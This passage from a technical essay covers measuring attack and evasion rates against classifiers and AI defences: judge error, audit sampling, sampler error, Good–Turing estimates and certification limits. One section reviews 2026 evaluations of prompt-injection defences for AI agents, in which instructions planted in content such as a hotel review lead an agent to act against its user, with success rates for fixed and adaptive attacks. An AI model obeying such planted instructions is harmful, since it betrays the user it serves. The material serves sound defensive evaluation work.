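With 10,000 judged attacks, 2,000 hand-labelled failures and 100 hand-labelled evasions, the standard error is 0.0028, which is larger than the estimate. The uncertainty in $f$ accounts for about 80% of the variance and the uncertainty in $d$ for less than 0.1%. Judging a million attacks instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.0025. To get a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator would need about 246,000 hand-labelled failures, even with an unlimited number of judged attacks. An expert who spent five minutes on each failure would take about ten years to label them.

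The same problem arises in medical testing. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) re-examined a survey in which 50 of 3,330 Californians tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known not to have the antibodies. This left $f$ so uncertain that the 95% interval for the true rate ran from 0 to 1.8%, whereas the original study had reported 2.5% to 4.2% after adjusting for demographics.

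If the reported rate is lower than the estimate of $f$, the corrected loss is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero and calculates intervals by resampling the judge's error rates along with the data. An evaluator who reports zero also needs to give the interval. In the example, if the 2,000 failures contained 20 false positives, the 95% interval for $f$ would run from 0.0061 to 0.0154. The corrected loss is 0.0066 at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end.

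The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the evaluation as in the hand-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that, under this assumption, an evaluator can reuse the error rates for different models. Reusing them is risky for attacks, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the model under attack.

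### Auditing a sample by hand

The evaluator can avoid that assumption by hand-labelling a random subsample of the attacks in the evaluation itself. Let $\bar Y$ be the share of real evasions in the subsample, $\hat R_{\text{sub}}$ the judge's reported rate there, and $\hat R$ its reported rate over all the attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which combines them as

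$$\hat L = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat R - \hat R_{\text{sub}}).$$

If the judge flags a larger share of all attacks than of the subsample, the subsample probably contains too few evasions, and the second term raises the estimate. With $\lambda=0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and with $\lambda=1$ the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels to the judge's overall rate. For any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

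A good judge saves a lot of labelling when evasions are common. With a loss of 0.3, $f=0.1$ and $d=0.9$, the evaluator needs about 40% as many hand labels as without the judge, provided that the judge labels a very large sample. When evasions are rare, it saves almost none. In the example with a loss of 0.0022, 500 random hand labels out of 10,000 attacks give a standard error of 0.0021 without the judge. With the judge, the best choice, $\lambda \approx 0.17$, reduces the standard error to 0.0020, while $\lambda=1$ raises it to 0.0044.

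The judge is more useful for deciding which attacks to check. Of the 10,000 attacks, it flags about 120. The evaluator can check all of those and use the other 380 labels on a random sample of the 9,880 unflagged attacks. The estimate is the number of real evasions among the flagged attacks, plus 26 for each evasion found in the unflagged sample ($9{,}880/380=26$), all divided by 10,000. The standard error falls to about 0.0009, less than half that of the random audit. This design doesn't need an estimate of $f$, because a person checks every attack the judge flags.

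Missed evasions are now the main problem. One evasion among the 380 unflagged attacks checked would add 0.0026 to the estimate, more than doubling it. Even if none is found, the 95% upper bound on the evasion rate among unflagged attacks is 0.0078. The audit therefore gives a good lower limit on the loss with few labels, but a good upper limit requires checking many more attacks that appear to have failed.

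Human labels contain errors as well. In one of Mu's collections, three people labelled each response, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Labellers may also defer to the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases people towards it. An evaluator can reduce this bias by hiding the verdict and shuffling the flagged and unflagged attacks together.

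## What the confidence bound leaves out

If an evaluator draws 29,956 attacks on a spam filter and none evades it, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the average-attack loss is below 0.01%. But suppose the sampler produced only misspellings and synonyms, while real spammers hide their text in images 5% of the time, and the filter can't read images. The loss from real spammers is then at least 5%, which is 500 times the bound. The bound is still correct, because it applies only to attacks from the sampler.

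Let $L_p$ be the average-attack loss under the evaluator's sampler and $L_r$ the loss under the attacks that real attackers send. The error of the estimate $\hat L$ has two parts:

$$\hat L - L_r = (\hat L - L_p) + (L_p - L_r).$$

A confidence bound covers only the sampling error, $\hat L - L_p$, which shrinks as the evaluator draws more attacks. It leaves out the sampler error, $L_p - L_r$, which more draws would not change.

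To limit the sampler error, the evaluator has to assume something about real attackers, such as that they are at most $M$ times as likely as the sampler to send any given attack. The expected loss against them is then at most $M L_p$. With $M=10$, the bound of 0.01% becomes 0.1%. This value of $M$ might be reasonable for spammers who use the same bulk tool with different settings. But a spammer who always sends one chosen variant of a 20-word message is $5^{20}$ times as likely to send it as a uniform sampler, so $M$ would have to be at least $5^{20}$, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

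### Rare for the sampler, easy for the attacker

A classifier can have a very low evasion rate and still be very easy to evade. For example, a linear classifier might add up a weighted score over 10,000 features and change its label when the score crosses a threshold. The inputs at the threshold form a flat boundary. Suppose the attacker may move an input by a distance of up to $r$, and the boundary is only $0.05r$ away.

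A sampler that takes a step of length $r$ in a random direction will almost never cross the boundary. Only the part of the step that points straight at the boundary counts. In $d$ dimensions this part averages zero and has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt d$, because the step is spread over $d$ perpendicular directions and favours none of them. With 10,000 features the standard deviation is $0.01r$, so crossing the boundary takes a deviation of five standard deviations:

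$$\theta \approx \Phi(-0.05\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(-5) \approx 3\times10^{-7}.$$

An attacker who steps straight towards the boundary always crosses it after moving little more than a twentieth of the permitted distance. In the table, the boundary stays at a distance of $0.05r$ while the number of features varies.

| Features | Random step evades | Directed step evades |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | always |
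| 1,000 | 5.7% | always |
| 10,000 | 0.00003% | always |
| 100,000 | about $10^{-54}$% | always |

An evaluator who ranked these classifiers by evasion rate would call the last one by far the safest, although a directed attack works equally well on all four. PROVERO's adversarial density has the same weakness because it is also a rate under random changes.

With 10,000 features, an attacker who takes random steps needs about 3.5 million attempts on average to evade the classifier. An attacker who can see the score needs at most 10,001 queries to work out the right direction, because the score depends on 10,000 weights and a constant.

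A large drop in the evasion rate can also correspond to a small increase in the distance to the boundary. If the boundary were at $0.01r$, the random step would evade 16% of the time. Moving the boundary from 1% to 5% of the permitted distance cuts the evasion rate by a factor of about 550,000, but the attacker still needs only 5% of that distance to reach it.

### Concentration of measure

Real classifiers are rarely linear, but Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a similar result for any classifier whose inputs come from a concentrated distribution. In such a distribution, if a set of inputs has a probability of at least one half, nearly all other inputs are close to it. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest probability that can lie further than $b$ from such a set.

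Suppose the classifier's ordinary error rate $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\alpha(b)$. Then more than half of all inputs are within distance $b$ of an input that the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise, the inputs further than $b$ from every mistake would have probability at least one half, and by the definition of $\alpha$, all but $\alpha(b)$ of the inputs would be within $b$ of this set. Since the mistakes have probability $\varepsilon > \alpha(b)$, at least one mistake would be within $b$ of the set, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again to the inputs within $b$ of a mistake shows that almost all inputs are within a somewhat larger distance of a mistake.

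Inputs with $n$ independent features are an example. If distance is the number of changed features, the share of inputs within $b$ changes of a mistake is at least

$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, at least 99% of inputs are within 304 changes of a mistake. If the error rate is one in a million, the number rises only to 430.

The argument works for any set of bad outcomes, so it also applies to an attack sampler. If the sampler chooses 10,000 features independently and one draw in a million evades, 99% of its draws are within 430 changes of an evasion. The result is much weaker for short inputs. For a 20-word message with an evasion rate of 0.001, the formula gives 16 word changes, whereas three are enough to evade the keyword filter.

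Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated in this sense, and the features of real emails are not independent. The theorem also covers every kind of mistake, so the nearest one to a spam message could be a harmless email that the filter wrongly blocks, which is no use to a spammer. It shows only that a mistake exists nearby, and finding it could still be hard.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in 2026

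Several evaluations from 2026 show how large the sampler error can be. They tested defences for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review, to make it do something the user didn't ask for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a fixed, hand-written attack and against attacks that an automated search adapted to each defence. The table shows success rates for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

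| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

If the 0.0% rate for PIGuard came from 400 independent cases, the 95% upper bound would be 0.75%. The measured rate under adapted attacks is nearly 40 times that. The gap depends on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

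In a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak, the adaptive search had a lower success rate than the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues explain that each adapted attack had to differ from the search's starting attacks, so the search couldn't resend one that already worked. Real attackers can, so an evaluator should treat the higher of the two rates as the better lower limit on what they can achieve. The search also beat or tied four earlier adaptive methods on every defence except DRIFT, which shows that even a search that usually does well can miss successful attacks.

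Among the defences that held up, CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and restrict the agent's actions accordingly, however an attacker words the injection. This is a reason to trust them regardless of which attacks the evaluator tried, provided the restrictions are correct.

The choice of inputs can cause a similar error. Adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded on 17.3% of tasks in which the user specified everything, and on 54.2% of tasks in which the action depended on the content, such as "do everything on my to-do list". A benchmark with few open-ended tasks would therefore understate the risk for users who often assign them.

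In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the gap comes from easier targets. Rates measured on 40 cases are also imprecise. A success rate of 50%, the highest they report for several of the defences, has a 95% interval from 34% to 66%.

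Reported success rates are higher when the attacker knows how the defence works. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web agents on sites with misleading pop-ups. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots (10 defence configurations) and against agents that also read the page's code (11 configurations). The attacker in *AutoDojo* didn't know which defence was in place, so the two sets of results describe different attackers.

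### Types of evasion that nobody has seen

An evaluator can estimate how often the same sampler would produce something new. Suppose the evaluator has collected 500 evasions and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next evasion is of a new type is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{500}=2.4\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ the number of evasions. To see why, set aside one of the 500 evasions and check whether its type appears among the other 499. It doesn't for exactly 12 of the 500, so 2.4% of the evasions would have been new had they come last. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes.

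*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies this and related methods from ecology to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once or twice. If 12 types of evasion occurred exactly once and six exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen types is $12^2/(2\times 6)=12$. Another 500 evasions would be expected to reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance of a new type to about 0.9%. The estimate of 12 unseen types is probably too low, because extremely rare types leave no trace in the sample.

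The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the evasions. Sorting all 500 into a few broad families might leave no type seen only once, which would make the estimate zero. The standard error here is also about one percentage point, so the 2.4% could easily have come out as 1.5% or 3.5% by chance.

More importantly, the 2.4% applies only to further evasions from the same sampler. If the sampler never hides text in images, the 500 evasions give no evidence of how often that works, and every evasion by a spammer who uses only hidden text is of a new type. Böhme adds that such guarantees cover only failures that the test can detect, so the count also omits any evasion that the judge can't detect.

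In fuzzing, the method can also produce a bound when no input has revealed an error. An error would be a new type of behaviour, so the chance of an error is at most the chance of new behaviour. Suppose 30,000 generated inputs reveal no error and exercise 60 parts of the program exactly once each. The estimated limit on the chance of an error is $60/30{,}000=0.2\%$. For independent draws, the zero-evasion rule from earlier gives a much tighter limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour remains unexplored.

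### When the tester learns

Modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and build further inputs from them. This breaks the assumption that all draws come from the same distribution. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the result adaptive bias. The probability of finding a particular error rises during the test, so an estimate based on the whole test can be too low by the end.

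Suppose an evasion needs two tricks, and a random attack has a 0.001 chance of containing each one. An adaptive tester makes 9,000 attempts before discovering that one of the tricks helps, then includes it in every later attempt. Each attempt's chance of evasion rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. After 1,000 more attempts, there is a 36% chance that the tester has seen no evasions. In that case, the zero-evasion rule would give an upper bound of 0.0003, less than a third of the current evasion rate.

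Good–Turing estimates can also be too low. When a tester finds a new behaviour and builds on it, later inputs tend to repeat it, so a type that would have occurred once soon occurs many times. This reduces the number of types seen once, which lowers the estimate even if the tester is getting better at finding new types.

Böhme and colleagues propose new estimators to deal with adaptive bias, but the bias remains a problem for related quantities. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that it prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

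One way to avoid the problem is again to treat each whole campaign as one draw and count the types found in exactly one campaign. If 50 campaigns produce 12 such types, the expected number of new types in another campaign is about $12/50=0.24$.

### Certifying with a finite number of queries

An evaluator who can only submit inputs and read the labels cannot always estimate the worst-case loss. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that whether this is possible depends on what the evaluator knows about the classifier and on the shape of the attack space.

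Suppose each input is a point in a plane, and the evaluator knows that the classifier's boundary is a straight line. The attacker can move the point anywhere within a diamond centred on it. If the line cuts the diamond, at least one corner is on the opposite side from the centre. Five queries, one at the centre and one at each corner, are therefore enough to determine whether any attack on that point succeeds. Repeating this for 18,445 random inputs takes 92,225 queries, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives the worst-case loss to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

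Certification becomes impossible if the diamond is replaced with a circle. Whichever points the evaluator queries, one line can cut a thin slice from the edge of the circle without separating any of those points, and another line that gives the same answers can just miss the circle. No finite number of queries can distinguish the two cases. The proof covers only evaluators who don't randomise their queries, and Ashtiani and colleagues leave randomised queries to future work.

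Certification becomes possible again if the evaluator accepts some tolerance $\gamma$. Suppose the attacker's circle has radius 1, and the evaluator may also count a point as vulnerable if an attack within radius $1+\gamma$ succeeds. The evaluator can then replace the diamond with a polygon that fits between the two circles and query its corners. The polygon needs 8 corners for a tolerance of 10%, 23 for 1% and 71 for 0.1%.

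High-dimensional inputs can require far more queries. For the linear classifier with 10,000 features, suppose the evaluator can submit only permitted attacks and sees only the labels. Each query crosses the boundary for at most $3\times10^{-7}$ of the directions in which the boundary could lie. Any plan with fewer than about 3.5 million queries per input therefore fails to cross the boundary for some direction, even if the evaluator knows that the classifier is linear and how far away the boundary is.

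Ashtiani and colleagues use the term "witness set" for a finite set of queries whose labels always reveal whether an input is vulnerable. The corners and centre of the diamond are one example. The keyword filter from earlier needs only one query, because if any variant evades it, the variant with all 20 words altered does too.

If an attacker could always find an existing evasion by trying a fixed list of queries, that list would also be a witness set, meaning the input would be safe if every query on it failed. When a search that only usually finds evasions fails, the input may still be unsafe.

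An evaluator who knows nothing about the classifier's structure may have no shortcut. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that treat a single point in the plane differently from all others. However many points the evaluator queries, the special point could be somewhere else, and allowing a tolerance doesn't help. A spam filter with one evading variant per message is a finite version of this problem. The evaluator could certify it, but might have to test all $5^{20}$ variants of each message.

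### Whether a conditional bound is worth having

Critics can argue that sampled bounds do more harm than good. A statement such as "below 0.01% with 95% confidence" sounds like a claim about security, and people who repeat it tend to leave out the sampler. Developers can also improve the number without improving security. Ma and colleagues warn that a defence can score well on fixed attacks by recognising their superficial wording. As developers work to lower the loss under one sampler, that loss becomes less informative about other attacks.

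But organisations have to decide when to stop testing even if they have no bound. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk was acceptable, and individual researchers decided mostly from experience. Other people can at least check and dispute a bound with a stated sampler.

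The case for sampled bounds is strongest in regression testing, which checks whether a new version has made anything worse. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 10,000 attacks on two versions of a filter. The old version lets through 104 attacks and the new one 150, and 96 of these get through both. The estimated loss has risen by 0.0046. Because the attacks are the same, only the 62 on which the versions differ contribute to the standard error, which is about 0.0008. With a separate sample of 10,000 attacks for each version, it would have been about 0.0016.

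A higher loss in such a test is strong evidence of a problem, because attackers could use the new evasions. A lower loss is weaker evidence of an improvement, since the developers may have fixed the classifier only against the attacks that the sampler produces.

Comparing defences is even riskier. PIGuard ranked first of the four defences in the table under the fixed attack in *AutoDojo* but third under adapted attacks, while the other three kept their order. Fixed attacks can also fail to distinguish defences. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective.

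The critics are right that a sampled bound alone is not enough to approve a system that skilled attackers will target. For such systems, the evaluator should also report the result of an adaptive search, for example "at most 0.1% of random variants evade, but a search found an evasion for 40% of messages". For routine comparisons, the evaluator can keep some attack families secret from the developers, as Anthropic did when it kept some kinds of jailbreak out of its classifiers' training augmentations. If the loss decreases for the known families but not for the secret ones, the developers have probably fitted the filter to the sampler.
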